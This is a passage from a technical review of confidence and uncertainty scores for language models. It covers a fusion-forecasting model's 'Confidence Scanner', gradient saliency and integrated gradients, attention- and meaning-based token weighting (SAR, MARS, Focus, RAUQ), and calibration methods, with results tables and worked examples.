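It is also unclear whether the entropies measure confidence in the forecast. A language model learns to predict the next word of a text, but LPI-LLM also gives it vectors computed from the laser pulse, which don't correspond to words. If the last 50 positions hold these vectors, the frozen model has no correct next word to predict. If they hold the end of the prompt instead, the words are real, but their entropies depend largely on how the prompt is phrased.

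The entropies could still happen to be useful. They depend on hidden states that respond to the laser pulse, so they might rise for unusual pulses, which are also harder to forecast, though nobody has shown this.

The language model may not improve the forecasts at all. Tan, Merrill and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?*, tested three forecasting systems built on language models, including Time-LLM and GPT4TS. They made three simpler versions of each, one with the language model removed and two with a small untrained network in its place, and then trained the rest of the system as usual. On 13 datasets with two error measures each, at least one simpler version beat the original in all 26 comparisons for Time-LLM and in 19 for GPT4TS.

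These counts make the language models look worse than they are, because each one had to outperform three other versions. If all four versions were equally good, the original would lose about 19.5 of 26 comparisons, which is almost exactly the GPT4TS result. For Time-LLM, removing the language model lowered the mean absolute error on 8 of the 13 datasets and raised it on 5. These results suggest that the language models added little or nothing. Shuffling the input series also made no appreciable difference, and the language models didn't help when only 10% of the training data was available.

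Qiu, Tong and colleagues (2026) later found benefits at a larger scale in *Rethinking the Role of LLMs in Time Series Forecasting*. They trained on 55 datasets together and tested on 10 of them and 7 new ones. With a frozen GPT-2, the version with pretrained weights beat the version with random weights on all 17 test datasets. It also beat a version with no language model on 6 of the 10 familiar datasets and 6 of the 7 new ones. The frozen random model was worse than no language model, so what GPT-2 had learned from text mattered. But Qiu and colleagues accept that removing the language model changes little when data are scarce. Their full collection has 8 billion observations, while LPI-LLM's 80 training shots have 32,000 time steps.

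*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, calls the evidence mixed. It warns that removing the language model while also changing the encoders or the tuning budget tests a different system. Chen and colleagues didn't publish a version of LPI-LLM without its language model. They tried four language models, and the errors ranged only from 1.90 to 2.15, so the choice of language model seems to matter little.

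The effect of the prompt is the best sign that the language model contributes. On the validation shots, replacing a generic prompt with one about fusion lowered the error from 2.01 to 1.19. Including only numbers such as the minimum and maximum of the laser signal lowered it to 1.58, while including only background about the experiment and instructions for the task lowered it to 1.46. The hidden states therefore probably carry useful information to the head. However, the Confidence Scanner also relies on the word probabilities, which none of these experiments tested.

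### Entropy and numerical predictions in words

Better evidence on entropy comes from models that write their numerical predictions as text. Dhaliwal, Tadayon and colleagues (2026), in *From Critic to Confidence*, had Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters estimate the carbohydrates in 4,826 described meals and the prices of 3,784 household appliances. The models reasoned in words before giving a number. The entropy score averaged token entropy over the whole response, calculated from the 20 most likely tokens at each step, and converted the result to a confidence between 0 and 1. It used no gradients, so this is a test of entropy alone.

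The measure of success was the area under the sparsification error, or AUSE. To compute it, a program discards predictions one at a time, starting with the least confident, and tracks the average error of those that remain. It then repeats this in the ideal order, largest error first. The AUSE is the area between the two curves, so zero is perfect. In the earlier example with errors of 1, 2, 5 and 9 and confidences of 0.9, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2, both orders discard the 9 first. The confidence order then discards the 2, which leaves an average error of 3, while the ideal order discards the 5, which leaves 1.5.

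Some of the models were fine-tuned on worked examples. Others were trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward that shrank as the error grew. For carbohydrates, an error of 7.5 grams gave about 75% of the maximum reward and an error of 30 grams about 1%. Reinforcement learning of this kind also trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward. After training, Dhaliwal and colleagues used that prediction as a confidence score. The table gives the AUSE for the 8-billion-parameter model, in grams or dollars.

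| Confidence score | Carbohydrates, fine-tuned | Carbohydrates, reinforcement | Prices, fine-tuned | Prices, reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 4.42 | 4.56 | 7.05 | 9.80 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 4.65 | 4.82 | 7.49 | 9.75 |
| Confidence stated in words afterwards | 5.57 | 4.18 | 10.08 | 8.78 |
| Critic | not available | 2.58 | not available | 2.52 |

After ordinary fine-tuning, entropy was the best score for both tasks in both the larger and smaller models, but it was still weak. If the errors followed an exponential distribution, discarding predictions at random would give an AUSE of about 0.64 times the mean error, or 6.3, 6.7, 7.6 and 8.8 for the four columns. The real distributions may have longer tails, which would raise these figures. Compared with this rough baseline, entropy contained some information about errors in carbohydrates and very little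 about errors in prices.

Averaging over the reasoning text can't be the only reason, because the probability of the answer's tokens alone did about as well as entropy. The critic did far better, so the meal or product description and the model's response contain a lot of information about the likely error that entropy doesn't capture. But the critic had the advantage of learning from the errors on thousands of training examples (26,549 for carbohydrates), and a fusion team with 80 training shots has much less to learn from.

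This was also an easier setting for entropy than LPI-LLM's, because the Qwen models' token probabilities determined the numbers they wrote.

### A test that would decide the matter

The team could get a much better answer from the existing 100 shots. Training LPI-LLM takes about 30 minutes on two processors, so ten training runs would take about five hours. If each run left out a different tenth of the shots, the team would have a held-out forecast for every shot. They could then compute the rank correlation between confidence and absolute error within each shot and average the correlations over all 100. To judge whether a difference is due to chance, they would treat the shots as the sample rather than the 40,000 time steps.

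The correlation between the combined score and forecast error means little without baselines for comparison. Random weights can serve as a baseline within a shot if they vary as smoothly over time as the real ones. Uniform weights can't, because they give all 400 time steps the same score. Another control would keep the real weights but shuffle the entropies among the tokens. If the shuffled scores tracked error equally well, the entropies would be contributing nothing.

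Comparing the score with two simple baselines would test whether it only follows the pulse. One baseline is the size of the forecast, since large signals allow large errors. The other is the average error at each time step in other held-out shots, which is the same curve for every new shot. The Confidence Scanner would have to track error better than both baselines to show that it responds to the individual forecast.

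The most demanding baseline is an ensemble. The team could train five copies of the trainable parts from different random starting points and measure uncertainty by the spread of their forecasts at each time step. This would take about 25 hours for all ten groups. Unlike word entropy, the spread measures uncertainty in the forecast directly, in volts, but copies trained on the same shots can make the same mistake.

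A physicist choosing between two designs would find it more useful to test whether the score ranks whole shots by their total error. Uniform weights are a fair baseline for this test because the plain average of the entropies differs from shot to shot. With the ten original test shots, a rank correlation would need an absolute value of about 0.65 to be statistically significant, but with 100 shots about 0.2 would be enough. If the plain average ranked the shots as well as the Confidence Scanner did, the gradients would be unnecessary for choosing between designs.

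## Does saliency identify the tokens that matter, and do other weights do better?

The Confidence Scanner can fail if the word entropies carry no information about the forecast or if the saliencies pick out the wrong tokens. Researchers have studied the second problem for years, mostly in image classifiers, because saliency is a popular way to explain what a network responds to. Other methods weight tokens without gradients, using either each token's effect on the meaning of the answer or the model's attention.

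### When a decisive input has no gradient

A derivative measures the effect of a small change, which can be very different from the effect of removing something altogether. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable example:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so the saliency of x is zero, even though setting x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. This is saturation. The vanishing gradient of a confident prediction is another case of it, since ln p barely changes with the logits once p is close to 1.

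The head of LPI-LLM can saturate too, because its GELU function is nearly flat for large negative inputs. At −4, its slope is about −0.0005. If a token's hidden state keeps one of the head's units switched off by holding its input at −4, the forecast might be quite different without that hidden state, but almost no gradient passes through the unit. The softmax then gives the token no more weight than a token with no influence. In the earlier example with entropies of 0.2, 1.0 and 2.5 nats, the score would be −1.23, the same as if no token mattered, even if the forecast depended entirely on the first token.

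Sundararajan and colleagues propose integrated gradients as a remedy. The user picks a baseline input x′ that stands for the absence of information. The program moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies by the distance traveled:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × (average of ∂f/∂x_i along the path)

With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average slope is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so x gets an attribution of 0.5 × 2 = 1, which is the whole change in the output. With several inputs, the attributions always add up to the difference between the output at the real input and at the baseline. Approximating the average takes between 20 and 300 evaluations of the network.

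The attribution depends on the baseline, however. With a baseline of 1.5, x would get an attribution of zero, because the function is flat between 1.5 and 2. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) shows the same problem with pictures of handwritten digits. It compares two networks with identical outputs, one reading pixels on a scale from 0 to 1 and the other on a scale from −1 to 0. Integrated gradients gave different attributions for the two networks when the baseline was zero, which is black on the first scale and white on the second, but the difference disappeared when both used a black picture as the baseline. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest an embedding of all zeros, but it is less clear what would count as "no information" in the last layer of a language model, where the Confidence Scanner takes its gradients.

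Even with an agreed baseline, influence has no single definition. Suppose a function returns the smaller of two numbers, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Integrated gradients attributes the entire change in the output to the first number. The Shapley-Shubik method, which comes from economics and averages over the orders in which the inputs could change, attributes half to each number. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that the choice between these results seems somewhat subjective. Researchers have no true value to check saliency against, so they have had to test weaker properties.

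### Changing the gradients without changing the output

One such property is that two networks with the same outputs should have the same saliencies. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, show that this fails for a common kind of saliency, the gradient of a single logit. Take any function g of the input x and add it to every logit. The argument has two lines:

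e^(z_i + g) / Σ e^(z_j + g) = e^g e^(z_i) / (e^g Σ e^(z_j)) = e^(z_i) / Σ e^(z_j)

∂(z_i + g)/∂x = ∂z_i/∂x + ∂g/∂x

The first line shows that no probability changes, and the second shows that the gradient of every logit changes by an amount that depends on g. If g is 100x, the logit of Canberra becomes far more sensitive to x, while the probabilities of Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne are unchanged at every x. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) makes this kind of change to an image classifier. The altered network classifies pictures exactly as before, and heatmaps based on its probabilities are unaffected, but heatmaps based on its logits are badly distorted.

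Logit gradients in ordinary networks often look sensible. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest this is because a classifier's logits also act as a rough model of what the inputs in each class look like, and the gradients reflect that model. When they trained networks to make this implicit model more accurate, the gradients became more structured and more useful as explanations. Making it less accurate had the opposite effect. If they are right, a logit gradient partly shows what a typical member of the class looks like rather than what decided the prediction.

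Differentiating a quantity that depends only on the probabilities avoids the objection. SemGrad does this by differentiating ln p, which doesn't change when g is added to the logits. The objection also doesn't apply to the Confidence Scanner, which differentiates a forecast in volts. No softmax follows the forecast, so adding g would change the forecast itself.

A weaker version of it does. Srinivas and Fleuret also show that two networks can have nearly equal losses but very different loss gradients. This is possible because a small change in a function's value can come with a large change in its slope. For example, adding 0.001 × sin(10,000x) to a function changes its value by at most 0.001 but its slope by up to 10. So two heads could in principle make almost the same forecasts but weight the tokens quite differently. Training rarely produces ripples this extreme, but comparing saliencies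 between heads trained from different random starting points would show how much they vary in practice.

### Randomization tests

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether saliency depends on what a network has learned. In their first test, they replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer from the top, and recomputed the saliency maps. In their second, they shuffled the labels in the training data and trained networks until the networks had memorized more than 95% of the false labels. A map that looks the same after either change can't explain what the original network learned.

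Plain gradients passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed because its maps hardly changed even when the weights were random. The maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects in a picture without any learning. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. As the weights became random, the ranking of pixels by signed attribution soon became unrelated to the original. The ranking by absolute value stayed similar, and a bird was still visible in the maps, because the method multiplies the gradient by the picture.

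Adebayo and colleagues' results imply that visual inspection is a poor way to judge saliency maps. Chen and colleagues supported the Confidence Scanner in much the same way, with plots of confidence beside error. An easy test would be to recompute the score with random weights in their head. If that score followed the forecast errors as well as the real one, the learned saliencies would be adding nothing. Passing the test would prove little, though, because a saliency can depend on the learned weights and still point to the wrong token.

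### Saliency in language models

Grammar comes closer to giving a right answer about which tokens matter. In "the consultant that loves the parents", the next verb must be singular because "consultant" is, so a good saliency method should rank "consultant" above "parents". Ding and Koehn (2021), in *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models*, built four datasets on this idea, two for verb number and two for pronoun gender. They replaced the model's final layer with a small trained one that predicts only number or gender, similar to LPI-LLM's trained head.

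They also tested whether saliency stays consistent when "nun" and "son" are swapped for "woman" and "boy", and when the model is replaced with a smaller one that has learned to imitate it. Neither change should affect which positions matter. The table shows the range of results for a 16-layer transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over 30 copies of the input with random noise added.

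| Method | Ranks the right noun first | Correlation after swapping nouns | Correlation with smaller model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 55–78% | 0.37–0.55 | 0.10–0.29 |
| Integrated gradients | 73–85% | 0.48–0.54 | 0.22–0.45 |
| SmoothGrad | 84–99% | 0.60–0.78 | 0.57–0.69 |

The plain gradient was only slightly better than chance on the hardest dataset, where guessing would succeed about half the time. In an older type of network, the LSTM, it was worse than chance on all four datasets. The Confidence Scanner also uses plain gradients, but it takes them through a small head instead of a whole language model, and this much shorter distance probably makes them less noisy. Averaging them over noisy copies of the hidden states would still take little compute.

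The fusion paper doesn't explain how a gradient with 4,096 components becomes a single saliency value. Ding and Koehn multiplied each component of a word's gradient by the matching component of its embedding and added up the products. They also tried the length of the gradient vector, which did much worse.

These models were small by current standards, and Ding and Koehn warn against assuming that results hold even from one configuration to another. More recent evidence is indirect, but the 2026 experiments that perturbed token embeddings suggest that gradients in larger models contain some information about where an answer goes wrong.

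### Weights based on meaning

For answers in words, a more direct way to find out whether a token matters is to delete it. Duan, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Shifting Attention to Relevance*, do this in SAR, one of the methods in the SemGrad comparison. A separate language model compares the answer with and without the token and rates their similarity from 0 to 1. The token's relevance is 1 minus that similarity, and dividing each relevance by the sum gives weights that add up to 1. The token-level score is then

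Σ w_t × (−ln p_t)

where p_t is the probability of the token that the model chose. Duan and colleagues refer to −ln p_t as token entropy, but unlike the entropy used elsewhere, it doesn't depend on how the remaining probability is spread. A second, sentence-level step lowers the uncertainty of an answer when other sampled answers resemble it.

Bakman, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *MARS*, measure a token's contribution to correctness instead. They start from a network trained to judge whether an answer to a question matches a reference answer. They use the model's full answer as the reference and a copy with one phrase hidden as the candidate. The lower the network rates the copy, the more important the phrase. A softmax turns these ratings into importances u_t that add up to 1, and each token's final weight is half its importance and half an equal share:

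w_t = 1/(2L) + u_t/2

where L is the number of tokens. To save time, a small network with 110 million parameters learns to find the phrases and their importances in one pass.

The table applies both methods to the earlier answer "It is Canberra." The SAR weights are invented. The MARS weights follow from assuming that "Canberra" gets all the importance and that its two tokens share it equally.

| Token | −ln p | Equal weights | SAR | MARS |
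|---|---|---|---|---|
| It | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| is | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Can | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| berra | 0 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| . | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Weighted average | | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.14 |

Most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of "It" when the weights are equal, but SAR's weights shift most of it to "Can", the token that names the city.

The Confidence Scanner's softmax lacks the temperature used in MARS. Bakman and colleagues divide the ratings by 0.01 before the softmax, so a lead of 0.02 becomes a lead of 2. In the earlier fusion example with saliencies of (0.02, 0, 0), the same temperature would raise the first token's weight from 0.338 to 0.787.

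### Do these weights improve the score?

MARS has the clearer gains. Across five models and three sets of factual questions, it raised the AUROC of a single answer's length-normalized probability by an average of 2.8 points (100 is perfect). The gain was about 5 points on TriviaQA but little more than 1 on WebQA. Adding MARS to semantic entropy raised AUROC by only 0.7 points on average, perhaps because grouping answers by meaning already removes much of the uncertainty about wording. On 415 medical questions, whose answers often run to several sentences, the single-answer score rose from 62.4 to 62.9.

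SAR's token weights did better than equal weights, but barely better than an unweighted sum, when Duan and colleagues tested four instruction-tuned models on TriviaQA and SciQ. The average AUROC was 0.644 with equal weights and 0.678 with relevance weights. Adding up −ln p over all the tokens, with no weights and no correction for length, scored 0.675. The sentence-level step alone scored 0.727, and adding the token weights to it gave 0.724. On these tests, nearly all of SAR's advantage came from comparing whole answers.

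The grading may explain why the plain sum did so well. Duan and colleagues counted an answer as right if its Rouge-L score, which measures word overlap with the reference, was at least 0.5. In the usual version of Rouge-L, "The capital is Canberra" scores only 0.4 against the reference "Canberra", because three of its four words don't match. Under that version, longer answers are more likely to count as wrong, and the plain sum also grows with length.

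### Weights based on attention

A model's attention mechanism computes how much to draw on each earlier token when producing a new one. Every layer contains many attention heads, which do this in parallel with different results. The model already computes these attention weights when it generates the answer, so using them takes very little extra computation.

*Enhancing Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection with Stronger Focus* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) presents Focus, a method that combines attention with keywords. As Kang and colleagues describe it, Focus adds to each token's uncertainty some of the uncertainty of the earlier tokens it attends to. It then multiplies the result by a weight that favors names and rare words, and averages over the response. The added uncertainty is meant to catch cases where a model makes a mistake and then confidently elaborates on it.

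*HalluEntity* (2025) tested Focus and other scores on finding the false names and phrases within a response. SAR and Focus were the most effective. Focus avoids false alarms on words like "is" and "to" by ignoring them, but its preference for names means that it marks "American" and "A Bronx Tale" as doubtful even where they are accurate. Inherited uncertainty also helps catch errors but adds false alarms. In one response about the footballer Fernandinho, Focus caught errors at the end of a sentence that probability alone missed. Across responses, it missed fewer errors later in the text but wrongly flagged more of what was true.

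RAUQ, from Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads*, relies on a narrower signal. When Llama 3.1 8B said that Henry VIII holds a falcon in his portrait (the right answer is gloves and a dagger), one attention head that normally attends strongly to the preceding token largely stopped doing so at "falcon". Averaging over all the heads hides this pattern. RAUQ therefore picks, in each of the middle layers, the head that attends most to the preceding token over the whole answer. It then computes a confidence c_t for each token from the token's probability, the head's attention a_t to the preceding token, and that token's confidence:

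c_t = α p_t + (1 − α) a_t c_(t−1)

For models without instruction tuning, α is 0.2. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.9 and the token before it has a confidence of 0.8. If the attention is 0.7, the new confidence is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.63. If the attention is 0.1, the confidence falls to 0.24 with the same probability. The score for a layer is the average of −ln c_t, and RAUQ's final score is the highest layer score. This isn't a weighted average of token uncertainties, so RAUQ can flag an answer as uncertain even if every token had a high probability.

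RAUQ still misses some confident errors. Half of the 20 TruthfulQA answers it rated most certain were wrong, and most of these errors were common misconceptions.

*Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2025) uses attention to estimate uncertainty in answers reached through long chains of reasoning. Suppose a model writes "3 × 4" and concludes "12". Given "4", it assigns "12" a probability of 0.99. But it gave "4" a probability of only 0.7, and if it had written "5" instead (probability 0.3), it would have given "12" a probability of 0.01. Its confidence in "12" given only the question is therefore 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01 ≈ 0.70, which is lower than 0.99 because it includes the uncertainty about "4".

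Calculating an answer's probability exactly would require adding up every possible chain of reasoning. UQAC, a method from Li and colleagues, starts from the answer's tokens, finds the earlier tokens they attend to most, and repeats the search from those until it reaches the question. It keeps at most ten of these tokens, choosing those whose internal vectors best match the answer's. It then swaps in alternatives with a probability above 0.01, one token at a time, and adds up the probabilities of the resulting versions, about seven on average. The sum lies between 0 and 1, which makes it easier to interpret than an entropy. In tests on mathematics and reasoning problems with nine models of 1 to 9 billion parameters, Li and colleagues report better calibration than other methods that use similar amounts of computation.

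UQAC and RAUQ interpret attention in nearly opposite ways. UQAC scales down attention to the most recent tokens, because models attend to them whether or not they are relevant. RAUQ uses attention only to the preceding token. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) keeps RAUQ's formula but averages attention over all earlier tokens, including the question, on the theory that a model that ignores its input is relying on prior assumptions. Attention weights, like gradients, therefore don't directly measure a token's importance.

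### Weighted and unweighted scores side by side

Vazhentsev and colleagues also ran SAR and Focus, so their study is an independent test of those two methods, though not of RAUQ. The table gives AUROCs averaged over twelve datasets and four models with 7 to 10 billion parameters. The two rows without token weights are the average of −ln p per token and the probability of the whole answer. Simple Focus uses attention as Focus does, but drops the weights for names and rare words and the second model that Focus relies on.

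| Score | Questions | Summaries | Translation | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAUQ | 0.727 | 0.703 | 0.718 | 0.716 |
| Average −ln p | 0.714 | 0.711 | 0.704 | 0.710 |
| Simple Focus | 0.725 | 0.646 | 0.698 | 0.689 |
| Probability of whole answer | 0.720 | 0.649 | 0.686 | 0.685 |
| Focus | 0.697 | 0.668 | 0.675 | 0.680 |
| SAR | 0.710 | 0.614 | 0.696 | 0.673 |

Only RAUQ beats the unweighted average overall, by 0.006. SAR and Focus score below it. Focus did better on questions and translation without its keyword weights. SAR took more than nine times as long as generating the answer alone, mostly because it samples several answers, while RAUQ added 0.3% to the generation time. In the SemGrad experiments, another outside test, SAR clearly beat the answer's plain log-probability only on TruthfulQA.

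Vazhentsev and colleagues made the closest comparison for weighted entropy by replacing p_t with token entropy in RAUQ's formula and testing it on two instruction-tuned models. Plain mean token entropy scored 0.365 and RAUQ 0.379, on the same kind of scale as in the test of questions with several valid answers (0 for discarding answers at random, 1 for perfect). SAR scored 0.350, again below the unweighted score.

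Uneven weights therefore don't improve a score by themselves. The most direct evidence is an experiment by Bakman and colleagues that kept the importance of each phrase fixed and changed only which of its tokens received it. For Llama 2 7B on TriviaQA, equal weights for all tokens gave an AUROC of 70.2. Sharing a phrase's importance equally among its tokens raised this to 75.1, and so did giving it all to the phrase's most uncertain token. Giving it all to the least uncertain token gave 69.9, slightly worse than weighting all tokens equally.

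In the Canberra example, if all the importance goes to "berra", which always follows "Can", the model's doubt about the city hardly affects the score. Lowering the probability of "Can" from 0.844 to 0.4 would raise the score only from 0.10 to 0.17, compared with a rise from 0.18 to 0.63 if the importance were on "Can". On this evidence, weighting helps by finding the few tokens that determine which fact the model states. Random weights that add up to 1 would be a stricter control, but the main comparisons for SAR, MARS and RAUQ don't include them.

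### Gradients against attention

Vazhentsev and colleagues compared gradient weights with attention weights directly in one experiment. They computed integrated gradients for the layer after the attention mechanism in Llama 3.1 8B, split the results into one part per head, and used them in place of attention, leaving the rest of RAUQ unchanged. The table compares this version with others on the same seven datasets, using the 0-to-1 scale for discarding uncertain answers.

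| Version | Mean |
|---|---|
| Average −ln p | 0.377 |
| Probability of whole answer | 0.403 |
| RAUQ without attention | 0.329 |
| RAUQ with attention but no inherited confidence | 0.414 |
| RAUQ with attention | 0.444 |
| RAUQ with integrated gradients | 0.440 |

Integrated gradients did essentially as well as attention at measuring how much a token depends on the one before it for this purpose. Passing confidence from one token to the next without any such measure did worse than using probability alone. But removing attention from the formula amounts to setting it to 1 everywhere, and a lower constant might have done better. Much of RAUQ's gain over the average of −ln p also comes from SciQ, where that average scored 0.244 and RAUQ scored 0.506. The probability of the whole answer, which needs no weights, scored 0.459 on the same dataset.

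This result supports using gradients in general, but it is only weak support for the Confidence Scanner. The experiment tested one model and used integrated gradients, which avoid saturation, while the Confidence Scanner uses plain gradients. It also measured how strongly one token depends on another, not how strongly a forecast depends on a token. Comparisons between gradients and meaning-based weights are even less direct. SemGrad did better than SAR on TruthfulQA, but the two differ in much more than their weights, since SemGrad uses the size of the gradient as the uncertainty score rather than as a weight.

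SAR, MARS and Focus's keywords work on text but can't be used for the fusion forecast, because they need an answer in words and LPI-LLM doesn't write one. LPI-LLM does have attention weights, but like its entropies, they are the same for all 400 time steps. Only a method that goes through the prediction head can give each time step its own weights.

Deleting tokens, as SAR does, would still work with numbers. The program could replace one token's hidden state with its average over the training shots, run the head again, and record the change in the forecast, in volts, at each time step. Doing this for 50 tokens would take 50 runs of a small network. The method would detect many saturated tokens that a gradient misses and give a single number for each token and time step. Dividing the absolute changes by their sum, as suggested earlier for saliencies, would turn them into weights. The main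 risk, which Sundararajan and colleagues raise about deleting pixels from pictures, is that the altered input may be unlike anything the network saw in training, and the output may change for that reason alone.

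## How well calibrated are these scores on familiar kinds of data?

Better token weights can improve how a score ranks answers, but they don't turn it into a probability. Entropy measures spread and a gradient norm measures sensitivity, so a user can't tell from an entropy of 0.35 nats or a gradient norm of 5 how often such answers are right. To find out, someone has to mark a set of answers as right or wrong and compare the marks with the scores. The questions should come from a held-out set, which the model wasn't trained on, because it may do unusually well on questions from its training data.

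### Turning a score into a probability

Platt scaling fits a logistic curve, which rises in an S shape from 0 to 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(as + b))

Here s is the score, and a program chooses a and b to make the observed marks as likely as possible. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never falls as the score rises. The table shows both fits for eight invented answers, using minus the entropy as the score. The fitted logistic curve has a = 1.91 and b = 1.82.

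| Entropy (nats) | Answer | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | right | 0.84 | 1 |
| 0.2 | right | 0.81 | 1 |
| 0.3 | wrong | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| 0.4 | right | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| 0.6 | right | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | wrong | 0.53 | 0.5 |
| 1.2 | right | 0.38 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | wrong | 0.26 | 0 |

Isotonic regression starts with 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one. Wherever confidence would fall as entropy falls, it averages neighboring values until confidence no longer falls. The answers at 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6 nats therefore share a value of two thirds. A new answer with an entropy of 0.35 nats would get a confidence of 0.76 from Platt scaling and 0.67 from isotonic regression. At 0.15 nats, isotonic regression would give a confidence of 1 based on two answers. It can fit a rising curve of any shape, but it needs more data than Platt scaling to do so reliably.

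Neither Platt scaling nor isotonic regression can improve the ranking, because a rising function of one score cannot move a wrong answer from above a right one to below it. In the example, the right answer has lower entropy than the wrong one in 11 of the 15 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.73. Platt scaling preserves the order and therefore the AUROC. Isotonic regression raises it to 0.83 on these eight answers, but only because it was fitted to their marks and turns three wrongly ordered pairs into ties, which count half.

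Temperature scaling divides every logit by a constant T, chosen using the held-out set, before the softmax. With T = 2, the logits of 3, 1 and 0 for Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne become 1.5, 0.5 and 0, and Canberra's probability falls from 0.84 to 0.63. Unlike the other two methods, temperature scaling can change how answers rank by confidence, because it acts on the whole distribution. For example, if one token has a probability of 0.60 with a single rival at 0.40, and another has 0.65 with 35 rivals at 0.01 each, then at T = 2 the first falls to 0.55 and the second to 0.19.

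### Mathematical word problems

*From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (Ma, Schell and colleagues, 2026) tested these repairs on five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. It appears to be a version of the ICML 2026 paper *On Calibration of Modern Language Models*. The models reasoned in words before giving a number, and the simplest scores averaged the probabilities of the generated tokens. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on three sets of word problems. GSMHard is a version of GSM8K with larger numbers.

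| | GSM8K | SVAMP | GSMHard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.824 | 0.827 | 0.350 |
| ECE, whole response | 0.053 | 0.057 | 0.457 |
| ECE, final answer only | 0.166 | 0.169 | 0.622 |
| Final answer, temperature scaling | 0.080 | 0.084 | 0.091 |
| Final answer, isotonic regression | 0.056 | 0.020 | 0.064 |

For the final answer's tokens, the uncorrected ECE is close to the error rate in every column. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the two differ by no more than 0.001 on all three datasets. This happens when a model gives nearly every answer a probability close to 1. By the time the model writes its answer, its reasoning has already settled the answer.

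Averaging over the whole response gave a lower ECE than using the final answer alone in all 15 combinations of model and dataset. Ma and colleagues attribute this to small differences between right and wrong responses that accumulate. When they plotted average token probability as a response progressed, the curves for right and wrong responses started together and then separated.

That explanation accounts for some ability to rank, but much of the low ECE on the easier datasets is luck. On GSM8K, the average confidence must have been within 0.053 of the accuracy, so between 0.77 and 0.88. On GSMHard, if every bin was overconfident, it was 0.35 + 0.457, or about 0.81. Accuracy fell by more than half while confidence hardly changed. The average probability of a token in a worked solution happens to be about 0.8, which matches the accuracy on a dataset where the model gets about 80% right. The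 Brier scores on GSMHard support this. The whole-response score got 0.416 and the final-answer score 0.606, both worse than the 0.23 from reporting a confidence of 0.35 for every answer.

A confidence score that is always high has a low ECE wherever the model's accuracy is high. This effect also distorts comparisons between models, so *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues for controlling for accuracy.

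Another score in the study uses dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. Ma and colleagues kept the response fixed and ran the model several times with different parts switched off. For the final answer's tokens, they took the entropy of the average probability distribution and subtracted the average entropy of the individual distributions. The confidence is 1 minus this difference. If one run gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and another gives them 0.1 and 0.9, the difference is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368 nats and the confidence is 0.632. If both runs give 0.9 and 0.1, the difference is zero and the confidence is 1.

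This score had the lowest uncorrected ECE on GSMHard for all five models, between 0.03 and 0.19. But the team had already used marked answers to tune it, choosing the dropout rate for each model and dataset from 100 marked examples. The dropout rate largely sets the level of confidence. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, raising the rate from 0.10 to 0.20 raised the ECE from 0.16 to 0.58. On the GSMHard examples used for tuning, the best rate gave this model a Brier score of 0.230, about what it would get by giving every answer the same confidence.

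Rescaling needed few examples. For Llama-3.1-8B, 50 marked answers lowered the ECE substantially, and fewer were enough on GSMHard, because overconfidence shows up only in errors. If a model gets 94% of its answers right, a random sample of 50 contains about three wrong ones, compared with more than 30 if it gets 35% right. Ma and colleagues suggest including more errors in the sample. Users would then have to correct for the extra errors when fitting the curve, or the probabilities would come out too low.

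### Computer code

Code is easier to grade than prose because tests can check it automatically. *Functional Entropy* reports ECE and AUROC for five commercial models from 2024 and 2025. Its entropy scores are scaled from 0 to 1 and use either the average over the program's tokens or the most uncertain token. The table covers 1,055 Python problems.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE, average | ECE, worst token | AUROC, average | AUROC, worst token |
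|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.91 | 0.050 | 0.538 | 0.582 | 0.770 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.87 | 0.091 | 0.535 | 0.695 | 0.766 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 0.67 | 0.292 | 0.271 | 0.774 | 0.797 |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.366 | 0.251 | 0.760 | 0.768 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.51 | 0.444 | 0.082 | 0.776 | 0.779 |

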